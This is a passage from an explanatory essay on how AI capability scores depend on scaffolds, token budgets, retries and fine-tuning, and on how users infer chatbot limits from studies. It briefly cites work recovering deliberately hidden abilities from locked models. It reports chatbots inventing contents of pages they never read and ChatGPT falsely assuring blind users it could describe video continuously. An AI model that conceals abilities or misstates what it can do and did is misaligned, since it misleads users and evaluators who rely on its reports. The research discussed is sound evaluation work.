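On the standard setup, a tester who tried only low effort would have reported 17.5%, less than a third of the model's score at maximum effort. With the adapter, the effort setting hardly mattered. The gain from one method can therefore depend on which others are used. The adapter also cost less, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000 for the runs at maximum effort.

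OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the mechanism, using an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old material with a summary, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces).

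In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues raised the same model's score on the public games to 95.35%. Their scaffold has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. They reran the games that scored below 80 at a higher effort setting and kept the better result, so some of the gain comes from second attempts. Even so, in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13%, 38% or 95% on these games, depending on the software around it.

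ARC Prize keeps its standard setup plain because a scaffold can contain part of the solution, and the score then partly measures the work of the people who built it. The Decoder, a news site, describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted scaffold, scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The scaffold had given Opus a strategy for the first game that did not transfer to the second. The Decoder also reports that when OpenAI published its own results, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

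The Duke result is a good argument against counting custom strategies as the model's own ability, but a weaker one against the provider adapter, because a setting that preserves a model's own reasoning contains no knowledge of any game. ARC Prize now publishes both a standard score, which compares models on equal terms, and an adapter score, which shows how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Comparing models can be misleading because both kinds of score appear in the same column of ARC Prize's results table. That column lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% on the standard setup and GPT-6, less than two months later, at 99.95% with the adapter. GPT-6 scored 62.7% on the standard setup, so the improvement on equal terms was 55 points rather than 92, which is still very large.

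### A bigger budget

*Inference compute* is the computation a model may use while working on a task. Testers usually cap it by counting tokens, including those the model reads. When the cap is low, a model may run out of tokens before it finishes, which doesn't show that the task was too hard for it.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of raising the cap on inference compute. The study comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its main experiment used six models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit answers repeatedly. When the history grew too long, a summary replaced the earlier part.

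| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget | Increase | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | about 80 times | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4 times | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9 times | 0.3 |
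| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | about 600 times | 0.3 |

The two gains of 0.3 mean different things. SWE-Bench Pro already had a generous budget, and the study did not quite double it, so the small gain shows only that the usual cap was high enough for this way of working. HealthBench's budget grew about 600 times, yet its score barely rose. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that answering may depend on medical knowledge that the model either has or lacks, though the scaffold or the automatic grading could also be responsible.

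The gain on FrontierMath was measured on only 12 problems, so each problem is worth about 8 percentage points. Gains on both FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam also varied widely between models. A separate set of 71 hacking exercises provides firmer evidence that token caps can make models look less able than they are, because all ten models tested on it were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens.

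A fixed token budget can understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. Suppose an old model solves 40% of a set of problems within a million tokens and 42% within ten million, while a new one solves 50% and 65%. A test that stops at a million tokens shows an improvement of 10 points, while one that stops at ten million shows 23. The lower cap barely affects the old model's score because it can't solve most of the remaining problems at any budget. The new model can solve more of them, but the cap stops it before it finishes.

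The results fit this account on some of the tests. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while the later ones generally continued. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks, and on three of them the added tasks were clearly concentrated among the harder ones. On four of the six, however, newer models also needed fewer tokens for the tasks they could solve, which has the opposite effect because it helps them under a tight cap. The balance between the two effects depends on the test. The newest models in the main experiment are from March 2026, several releases behind the current ones.

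### Another try

More tokens also allow more attempts, and the rules for attempts can matter as much as the token budget. In half the runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model only that it had saved its answer. In the other half, they told it whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, gave it a score. The model could then revise its work or try something else. A run ended early if the model submitted three answers in a row that meant the same thing.

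Success rose by between 6 points (FrontierMath) and 17 points (Humanity's Last Exam) from the first submission to the best one, averaged over runs with and without feedback. Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further submissions added 25 points with it and 9 without. Many of those questions have short answers, so a model that learns it was wrong can rule out that answer and try another, and some of the 25 points may come only from guessing by elimination. On SWE-Bench Pro, further submissions added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, the researchers found no significant effect of feedback on whether a run eventually succeeded.

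A programmer with a good set of tests can realistically tell a model whether its answer is right, but someone who asks a chatbot to total an invoice and has no other way of knowing the total cannot. Even the runs without feedback overstate how well the model would serve this person, because the study credited a run if any of its submissions was correct, even though the model could not reliably identify which one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks, and most sharply on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

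A tester can also divide the same budget among several independent runs. Splitting it ten ways and counting a success if any run succeeded raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, and on HealthBench from 50% to 78%. For this comparison, a HealthBench answer counted as a success if it beat the median score. On FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro the gain was under 3 points, because each run needs a large budget to make progress. Newer models benefited less from splitting, and on FrontierMath three of them did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

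The HealthBench results therefore show that a flat curve does not necessarily mark a model's limit. Someone who had only raised the token budget would have seen no improvement over a 600-fold increase and might have concluded that the models could do no better. Ten separate runs with the same total budget often contained a better answer, though someone still has to pick it out.

### Further training

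*Fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on examples of the task, can bring out abilities that no wording of the request will. In *The Elicitation Game*, it was the only method that recovered the hidden programming ability from the most thoroughly locked models, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommend it wherever testers can use it.

Fine-tuning can also create an ability rather than reveal one. If a model fails at a task but succeeds after training on 100,000 worked examples, it probably learned the task from them. If 20 examples are enough, and the model then also succeeds at questions quite unlike them, it probably already had the ability and only learned to use it. There is no sharp line between the two cases, so the distinction drawn earlier between latent and absent capabilities, though easy to define, is often hard to apply. Hofstätter and colleagues avoided this problem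 because they knew in advance whether the ability was there.

In practice, developers rarely use one method at a time. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built a system around Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download). It scored 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard, using a single graphics processor and nine hours of running time. The system keeps notes on confirmed and rejected rules in files, tests its ideas in short bursts of moves, and for part of the run uses a version of the model that Frieder trained further, though never on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many such choices together. This makes it hard for a tester to decide when a model has shown everything it can do, since many modest improvements may still be possible after the obvious one has failed.

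### What depends less on the method

Starace cites two large studies that found results to be more stable across testing methods. In one, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Ndzomga (2026) examined 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations on eight benchmarks. Changing the scaffold made a model's score harder to predict, but the ranking of the models stayed stable. Someone who only wants to know which of two models is stronger may therefore not need perfect elicitation.

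Starace's own results agree with this only roughly. Haiku comes last with every scaffold and Sonnet is always behind GPT-5.5 and Gemini, but GPT-5.5, Opus and Gemini each come first with a different scaffold. (If the broken runs count as failures, Opus is no longer a contender, but first place still changes with the scaffold.) A ranking of many models with very different abilities can be stable overall even if the order at the top changes, and buyers mostly choose among the top models. Users also can't judge from a ranking whether a model is right often enough for a particular job, because that depends on its score, which changes with the scaffold.

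The other study, *Safety Under Scaffolding* by Gringras (2026), tested six leading models in four configurations, with 62,808 observations. Scaffolds had little effect on measured safety when the evaluation format stayed the same. This result limits how far the argument extends. Whether a model declines a harmful request may depend little on the software around it, because declining doesn't require a long chain of steps that a better scaffold could help complete. A model's willingness to do something can stay consistent across scaffolds even if its ability to do it varies a great deal. The condition about format also matters, because the format is part of the testing method.

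### Lower and upper bounds

Let E be a set of methods that someone could use, such as every prompt, tool and budget available to a company. The model's capability relative to E is the best it can do with any of them:

C(E) = max s(e), taken over all methods e in E.

A test of one method gives s(e), which can't be larger than C(E), so apart from sampling error a score is a *lower bound*. If a model solves 30% of a set of problems, it can solve at least 30% of them, but the test doesn't show whether it could solve the others with a different method. If it solves none, the lower bound is zero, which was already known. METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete. Starace reports that it spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the rest, and that it treats its published figures as reasonable lower bounds.

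Even a lower bound can be too high for a particular use. The model may have seen the answers in training, which is possible on GAIA because the answers Starace used are public. The scaffold may contain a strategy for the game being tested. The score may count the best of many submissions, when the user will see only the last. In each case the model did produce the right answers, but the test was easier than the task the user needs done.

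Establishing an *upper bound* requires a reason to think that no method in E would do much better. Several kinds of evidence can provide that reason, especially in combination, but a single failed test can't.

- More of everything stops helping. The score should stay flat as the budget grows, and also as the tester changes the scaffold, adds attempts and splits the budget. HealthBench passed the first of these checks and failed the last.
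- Fine-tuning fails too. If training on good examples barely raises the score, a better prompt is unlikely to.
- The same methods work on a planted ability. A tester can hide a comparable skill in a similar model, as Hofstätter and colleagues did, and check that the methods find it. A failure to find the skill in the real model then means more.
- The task needs information that the model can't get. If the last page of an invoice never reached the chatbot, no method will make it read the figures on that page.

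All but the last remain open to a method that nobody has thought of. This is a serious problem for anyone who must rule out a dangerous ability, because E then includes whatever a determined and well-funded group might try over months. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting results across a wide range of budgets, so that readers can at least see whether performance was still rising when the test ended.

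For a user with one product and one way of working, E is small, and an upper bound is within reach. If a request fails in n independent attempts, the success rate p for that request, asked in that way, satisfies

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

with 95% confidence. Ten failures in a row rule out a success rate above 26%, and thirty rule out one above 10%. A single failure, after which many people stop trying, rules out only rates above 95%.

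## How people infer limits from a few examples

When nothing on the screen shows whether a chatbot can do a task, people judge from the answers they have already seen. Someone who has watched it total an invoice correctly will probably trust it with the next invoice, and perhaps with a restaurant bill, but may draw no conclusion about whether it can handle a poem. Researchers have measured these inferences by showing people one or more answers and asking what they expect from the chatbot next.

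### One answer and the next question

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these inferences the *human generalization function*. A person starts with a belief b(x | f), the probability that model f will answer question x correctly. The person then sees how f answered a different question, x′, and whether the answer was right. The belief about x is now b(x | x′, f), and the change is

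Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

If seeing a correct invoice total raises someone's confidence about a restaurant bill from 70% to 80%, Δ is 10 points.

An ordinary test averages a model's results over a fixed set of questions. In daily use people pick the questions, and what they pick depends on what they have seen the model do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

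where h(x | f) is the share of the delegated questions that are question x, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

A model can do worse than another by this measure even if it does at least as well on every question. Suppose there are ten questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Model A can do only the arithmetic. Its user notices this, delegates only the arithmetic and gets all ten answers right. Model B can do the arithmetic and the multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus. Its user reasonably concludes that it is good at mathematics, delegates all thirty questions and gets twenty right, or 67%.

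B's user also has ten more right answers than A's, which an average doesn't show. If each right answer adds 1 and each wrong one subtracts c, A's user scores 10 and B's scores 20 − 10c, so B is the worse tool only when c is greater than 1. Vafa and colleagues prove that for any such pair of models (leaving out those that get everything right or everything wrong), the better model does worse under some choice of questions. The proof allows any choice, including giving the better model only a question it gets wrong, so it doesn't show how badly people choose in practice.

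### What people infer

To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements in an online survey. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections, covering school and university subjects, law, business and logic puzzles. Respondents estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise their estimate.

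Most randomly chosen pairs of questions did not change people's beliefs, so the researchers trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, to predict which pairs would, and used it to find more of them. On 492 test pairs, BERT ranked a pair that had changed beliefs above one that hadn't 81% of the time. A simple predictor that used only whether the observed answer was right did so 60% of the time. People's inferences therefore clearly follow some pattern. The test pairs came from the two extremes of BERT's earlier rankings, however, so ordinary pairs are probably harder to predict.

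Wrong answers change beliefs more often than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted a change with an average probability of 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. This difference need not be a bias, because a person who expects a model to succeed 80% of the time is more surprised by a failure than by a success and should learn more from it.

Not updating on most pairs is also sensible, since a right answer about a television comedy is poor evidence about chemistry. Problems arise when questions look related. In one puzzle, players in a football match swap positions several times and the model has to work out where each one ends up. Respondents who saw a correct answer to one such puzzle became more confident about another with almost the same wording, but Meta's Llama-2 70B solved the first and failed the second. *Humanity's First Exam* found the same kind of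 failure between sibling questions in the leading models of 2026. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers about a related inference. A person who can define a metaphor can usually recognise one, but models often pass one test of a concept and fail another that anyone who understood the concept would find easy.

People seem to make better inferences about each other than about models. In a side experiment with chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues mixed answers from people and models without telling respondents which were which. When respondents were confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if a person had given it. The experiment had only 15 human answerers and two kinds of question, so it is suggestive at best.

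### Does a better model mislead people more?

The paper's best-known result is that more capable models can do worse when mistakes are costly. It rests on a score called *weighted accuracy*. For a single question it is

ℓ = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α sets how much wrong answers count. Believing in right answers and doubting wrong ones both raise the score. Vafa and colleagues then divide the total by the highest total possible for that model, so that every score falls between 0 and 1.

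Each α corresponds to a level of caution. If using a right answer gains 1 and using a wrong one costs α, it pays to delegate when b is at least α(1 − b), which means when

b ≥ α/(1 + α).

The user delegates when success seems at least 50% likely if α = 1, and at least 99% likely if α = 99. These are the scores for four of the eight models in the study.

| Threshold | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 70B | Alpaca 7B |
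|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.512 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.384 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.381 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scores best of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds but worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, scores best.

At the 99% threshold, the best and worst scores differ by only 0.013. The scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and are published without margins of error. Almost all the weight at that threshold falls on the questions a model got wrong, and a strong model gets few wrong, so its score depends on few cases.

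A more serious problem is that the score leaves out how many answers a model gets wrong, because it is divided by the highest possible total. At the 99% threshold, the score is close to the average doubt about wrong answers, so GPT-4's 0.379 means that the average belief in its wrong answers was a little over 60%. For Alpaca it was about 61%. Suppose a weak model gets 600 of 1,000 questions wrong and people accept 61% of those answers, while a strong model gets 200 wrong and people accept 63%. The strong model would score lower at the 99% threshold, but its users would accept 126 wrong answers instead of 366. The table therefore doesn't show that a cautious person would be better off with Alpaca.

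The beliefs in the table are also simulated. BERT estimated how a typical respondent would react; nobody looked at GPT-4's answers and then predicted its next one. Since the survey never named a model, the simulated person starts with the same expectations of GPT-4 as of Alpaca. Those expectations then diverge only because GPT-4 gets more of the observed questions right. Each right answer tends to raise expectations of other answers, including ones that turn out to be wrong, so the method almost guarantees a slightly lower score for the strongest model. The simulated person also sees just one answer, while regular users see hundreds.

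All eight models are now several generations old. The mechanism could well apply to newer models too, because a run of excellent answers from any model gives people good reason to expect another. But to test the claim that stronger models mislead people more, researchers would need to study people making real decisions with current models and count the errors they accept.

### Easy failures and hard successes

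BERT's predictions give a clue to how people generalise. A right answer to a simple question about colours barely affected the expected performance on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer often did. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) propose an explanation they call *human projection*, in which people assume that whatever is hard for a person is hard for an AI. This assumption works when judging other people, because somebody who fails an easy sum is probably weak at mathematics generally, while failing a hard one is little evidence of that.

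Researchers tested the idea in 2023 with ChatGPT 3.5 and 414 school mathematics problems. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, and did about as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones. The 911 participants expected it to get 80% right, close to its actual score. But they expected about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, so they trusted it too much on the easy ones and too little on the hard ones.

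Participants then saw ChatGPT's answer to one more problem. A success on a very hard problem raised their expectations by about 13 points more than a success on a very easy one. A failure on a very easy problem lowered them by about 5 points more than a failure on a very hard one. Both reactions were mistaken for this model, because how hard humans found a problem was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it. More recent models can even do better on what humans find harder, as they did across the skill categories in *Humanity's First Exam*. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), which predicts success from a model's internal activity before it answers, likewise finds that what models find difficult in mathematics and programming differs systematically from what humans judge to be difficult.

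More experience doesn't necessarily correct the error. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants assigned 60 problems one by one to a person or an AI and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People succeeded 78% of the time on the easy set and 23% on the hard set, while the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard set. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 55% of participants settled on that policy and 34% gave the AI everything. When the researchers presented it as an anonymous black box, 73% settled on the best policy and 15% gave it everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but human-like presentation seems to encourage people to judge a machine as they would a person.

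Projection can also lead people to avoid a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents wrong answers from Dewey, a chatbot that usually answers parents' questions well. All the answers were equally useless, but some parents saw mistakes a person might make and others saw bizarre ones. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food is bizarre. Afterwards, 49% of those who saw the understandable mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the bizarre ones.

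### The diagram experiment

If failures on easy tasks are so damaging, a tool that makes them should lose more users than one that fails only on hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, preregistered this prediction and tested it on 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to a branching diagram with seven. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex.

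Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of $0.50 for each success. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so the bids measure reliance with money at stake.

The average bid fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids did not clearly differ by the kind of failure, averaging $0.23 after easy failures and $0.25 after hard ones (p = 0.161), so the results did not support the prediction.

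The study could have missed a small effect. The researchers planned the sample to detect a difference of about five cents, but two additional failures lowered bids by only two or three cents, and the data can't rule out an effect of that size from easy failures. Easy failures did lower people's stated expectations of AI slightly more than hard ones did (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five easy failures than after five hard ones.

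Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind an odd pattern of failures as long as it is easy to see, and "fails on simple diagrams" is about as easy to see as "fails on complex ones". The study's design allows another explanation, compatible with human projection. Both groups saw the same number of failures, so everyone who saw an extra failure on a simple diagram also saw an extra success on a complex one. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, the failure should lower expectations more than usual and the success should raise them more than usual, so the two effects would largely cancel. A user who first sees a chatbot fail at something trivial, and gives up before seeing it succeed at something difficult, has no such success to offset the failure.

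### One belief for many tasks

A chatbot does many kinds of work through the same text box, which tempts users to form a single opinion of its ability. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 people three tasks in random order, with ten rounds of each. The "AI" was a script, so the results won't go out of date with a particular model. It was right 30% of the time at finding grammar errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In every round, participants chose between the AI's answer and their own, saw the correct answer, and stated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

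Participants carried their opinions of the AI from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task went with a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Some of this could reflect people who are optimistic about everything. But the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting belief in an analysis that left out participants' stated beliefs. General optimism can't explain that result, because the order of tasks was random.

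Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of expectations between tasks as irrational, which is too strict. The participants could not have known that the three accuracy levels were unrelated, and a model that does one thing well often does other things well too. Carry-over is still risky in practice, because a good experience with pictures raised expectations of a grammar checker that was usually wrong.

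People may also overestimate how well an AI's ability on one topic predicts its ability on another. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, asked people to estimate another player's scores on 16 short quizzes about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. Some were told the player was a person and others that it was an AI, and the researchers had matched the two on each topic. Participants expected the AI's scores to rise and fall together across topics much more than a person's. Those who saw the true score after every quiz still hadn't learned the AI's strong and weak topics by the sixteenth. The AI systems were much weaker than today's, and opinions of AI may have changed since January 2023.

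Within a task, participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. The benchmark treats a person's starting belief as if it came from some number of imagined earlier trials, n₀. After the t-th real trial, the belief should change by

(f − m) / (n₀ + t),

where m is the belief before the trial, and f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose someone starts at 80%, with a confidence worth ten trials, and then sees the grammar checker get three out of ten right. The belief should fall to (8 + 3)/20, or 55%. At half speed it falls only to about 67%, and the true figure is 30%.

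The researchers worked out n₀ by asking participants how they would react to a right or a wrong answer, so the benchmark depends partly on those forecasts. The forecasts are noisy, which makes updating look slower than it is, so "half" probably exaggerates the slowness. Slow updating is still a plausible reason why people keep trusting a chatbot on tasks where it has failed them several times, and keep avoiding it on tasks where it has started to work.

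### What a run of successes shows

How confident should someone be after seeing a model succeed n times without a failure? The earlier bound for a run of failures applies here too, with success and failure swapped. It is the failure rate u at which the chance of n successes in a row, (1 − u)ⁿ, is 5%:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Successes in a row | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
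| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

When a model makes no errors in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is close to 3/n for n above about 30. Ten correct invoice totals in a row are compatible with a model that gets one in four wrong. A user who wants to rule out an error rate above one in a thousand needs about 3,000 successes without a failure. One failure in 100 trials raises the bound from 3% to 4.7%.

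The calculation uses only the trials themselves. Someone with good outside evidence, such as a colleague's 90 flawless invoices, can add it to ten of their own and reach the 3% bound, provided that the colleague's invoices were similar. Without such evidence, an ordinary user can notice that a model fails often, but can hardly ever distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 5%. That difference is unimportant for a poem, but it may determine whether to use the model at all for payments or doses of medicine.

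### Why a user's own trials are rarely representative

These bounds hold only if the trials resemble a random sample of the tasks the person will later hand over, and for several reasons they usually don't.

People test models on convenient examples. Suppose a model misreads 0.5% of clean invoice scans and 20% of phone photos of invoices. A bookkeeper who tries 100 clean scans has a 61% chance of seeing no errors, and if there are none, can correctly conclude that the failure rate on clean scans is below 3%. But if half of next month's invoices are photos, the model will misread about 10% of all the invoices. It may be hard to tell in advance which differences matter. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) had models predict entries in datasets and found that success varied widely even between entries from the same dataset. Doing well on some entries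 often did not carry over to others.

When people test a model repeatedly, they often run nearly the same trial each time. Sending one invoice ten times shows how consistently the model reads that invoice, but it may provide little more evidence about invoices in general than sending it once, because the best models' errors tend to be on particular questions that they miss every time.

Users also miss errors. If a user notices only a fraction d of the wrong answers, a run with no *noticed* failures gives a bound of

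(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d.

With 100 trials and half of the errors noticed, the bound is 5.9% instead of 3%. If the user never checks, d is zero and the run provides no evidence, however long it is. This may be the most common case, since people tend to delegate work they would rather not redo. The experiments above avoid the problem by showing participants whether each answer was right, so they probably make learning look easier than it is.

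Finally, people decide what to try next based on earlier results, like the cautious user in Gans's equations, so they may never correct the impression left by an early failure that was only bad luck.

A company can avoid most of this by drawing 300 invoices at random from last year's files, including photographs, running each one once through the product its staff will use, and comparing the totals with what it paid. A person with a dozen invoices a year has too few for this test and has to rely on other people's tests or check each total.

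## What users believe a chatbot can do

People have beliefs about what a chatbot can do before they see its first answer, and the interface may not correct them. The second premise of the argument is that the interface doesn't show where a model is reliable. One way to test this is to ask regular users of a product what it can do. If the interface made that clear, most of them would give the same, correct answer.

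### Siri's users

Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really bad PA*, interviewed 14 regular users of voice assistants, mostly Apple's Siri. Half of them said they didn't know what their assistant could do. Some felt overwhelmed by the possibilities, while others assumed there were very few. People who considered themselves less technical tended to start with higher expectations. After a failure, they were more likely to decide that the assistant couldn't learn, and they became less adventurous in what they asked.

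Nearly everyone started by playing with the assistant, for example by asking for jokes. One woman was surprised that it then struggled to understand her, because "she nailed the jokes". But the developers had written the jokes in advance, so they weren't evidence of any other ability. When an important task failed more than a few times, usually between two and six, people made up their minds about the assistant and often kept it only for basic jobs such as reminders. That is little evidence, since two failures in a row rule out only success rates above 78%, and six rule out only those above 39%.

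Fourteen volunteers can't show how common these beliefs were, and voice assistants have changed a great deal since. But the older assistants made some limits easier to see than today's chatbots do. When Siri couldn't handle a request, it often ran a web search instead, which Luger and Sellen's participants all saw as a failure. A chatbot often attempts the task anyway, so the user may not notice the limit.

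Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that many confusions come from treating a model and the product around it as one thing. The model is a fixed set of numbers produced by training, while the product may add web search, a calculator, stored notes about the user and various filters. When OpenAI added a tool for running Python code to GPT-4 in 2023, only paying subscribers who switched it on could use it at first. Two people could therefore type the same request into the same interface and hold the same belief about what would happen, but the belief would be true for only one of them.

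### Eight mistaken expectations

In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, for mistaken beliefs about what a chatbot can do. The users in WildChat talked to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 through a free website that could only receive and return text. Because it couldn't open web pages, run code, accept files or remember earlier conversations, the researchers could tell when a request assumed an ability the chatbot lacked.

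In the first phase, the researchers read 500 random conversations about the programming language Python and found signs of a misconception in 50. They agreed only moderately on which ones counted. Someone who asks whether a program "works", for instance, may think the chatbot can run it or may just want an opinion. For the second phase, the researchers kept the eight clearest kinds of misconception. Language models screened 11,429 conversations, and people then checked the candidates. After removing duplicates and conversations in other languages, the researchers had 754 candidates, 450 of which contained at least one of the eight misconceptions.

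The table shows the four most common kinds of request. The third column gives the share of conversations in which the chatbot said something like "I cannot" at any point. The last column is a rough count of users who made the same kind of request in more than one conversation, with each IP address counted as one user.

| What the request assumed | Conversations | Explicit refusal | Repeated by |
|---|---|---|---|
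| The chatbot can read a web page or other online source | 221 | 25.3% | 26 of 144 (18%) |
| It can calculate like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 7 of 77 (9%) |
| It can run code | 84 | 35.7% | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| It can produce an image, a sound or another non-text file | 62 | 62.9% | 0 of 62 |

The other four kinds appeared in only five to eight conversations each. Some users expected the chatbot to remember an earlier session, access their computer or know the latest version of a software library, and some typed "clear" as if it were a command.

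The 450 conversations are about 4% of those screened, but the share of users who were mistaken could be higher or lower. Some users in these conversations may have been testing the chatbot. Many more users could have held the same beliefs without typing a request that revealed them, and the automatic screening will have missed some requests that did.

Most of these requests would succeed today, because the leading chatbots can search the web, run code and make pictures. The way the replies concealed the missing abilities is of more lasting interest. One user linked to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse it. The model couldn't open the link, so it invented names for some of the columns. When the program crashed, the chatbot told the user to make sure that those columns existed in the dataset. Someone else pointed to a page of documentation and received "key points" from it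 that described a different method. (Why models claim abilities they lack is a separate question.)

### Failures a user can see

When a user asks a text-only chatbot for a picture, they get a refusal, a program that would draw the picture or a link that doesn't load, and can see that something is missing. But a summary of a page the model never opened looks just like a summary of one it did. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that users correct their beliefs about visible limits, because they see the failure and don't ask again, but can keep mistaken beliefs about hidden limits through many conversations.

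The last column of the table fits this idea. Users repeated requests to read web pages most often, and none of the 62 users who asked for a picture repeated the request. That result is unlikely to be due to chance, since it rules out a repeat rate above about 5%.

There are other explanations. O'Brien and colleagues point out that people who saw their request fail may have left, while those who received an invented summary had more reason to come back. The choice of data could also have contributed, because the study included only conversations that contained Python code. If someone asked for a picture again and received a refusal with no code in it, that conversation would be missing.

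Refusal rates don't fully match repeat rates. Refusals were about as rare for calculations as for web pages, yet users repeated requests for calculations only half as often. But in about half of the conversations about calculations, the user asked for a number and the chatbot brought in Python code, often instead of the answer. That is also a visible failure, even without the words "I cannot". It is plausible that visible failures discourage users from asking again, but testing this properly would require an experiment that randomly gave some users a clear refusal and others an invented answer, then counted who asked again.

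If the idea is right, it should apply to wrong invoice totals as well as to missing features.

### The silent camera

Users also differ in their ability to see a failure. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*, Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) asked eight blind or low-vision people to try a ChatGPT feature that answers spoken questions about a phone's live video. In two-hour sessions, participants did tasks such as telling spice bottles apart, finding an umbrella in a room and locating the stairs, with two researchers nearby for safety.

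The feature did well when the scene was still and the question was specific. For example, it correctly read the cocoa content of three chocolate bars and helped one participant tilt a bar to reduce the glare. But it spoke only when someone spoke to it. One man said he would rotate a bottle and asked ChatGPT to tell him when it could read the main label. ChatGPT agreed, then stayed silent while he rotated the bottle fully, so he guessed that it couldn't read the label.

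That was a reasonable guess, but ChatGPT was silent because it didn't comment unprompted in any of the tasks, whatever the camera showed. The man noticed the failure but blamed the wrong limit, so he might have stopped asking about labels when he only needed to ask again. Another participant worked around the problem by asking 18 times whether ChatGPT could see the umbrella. Noticing a failure is therefore not always enough to correct a belief, because the user also has to work out what failed.

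Most participants asked ChatGPT directly whether it could describe things continuously, and it wrongly assured them that it could. The app displayed a warning against using the feature for live navigation or for decisions that affect health or safety. But many of the people most at risk could not perceive the warning, because it disappeared quickly and the screen readers that blind people use couldn't read it.

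### Habits from older tools

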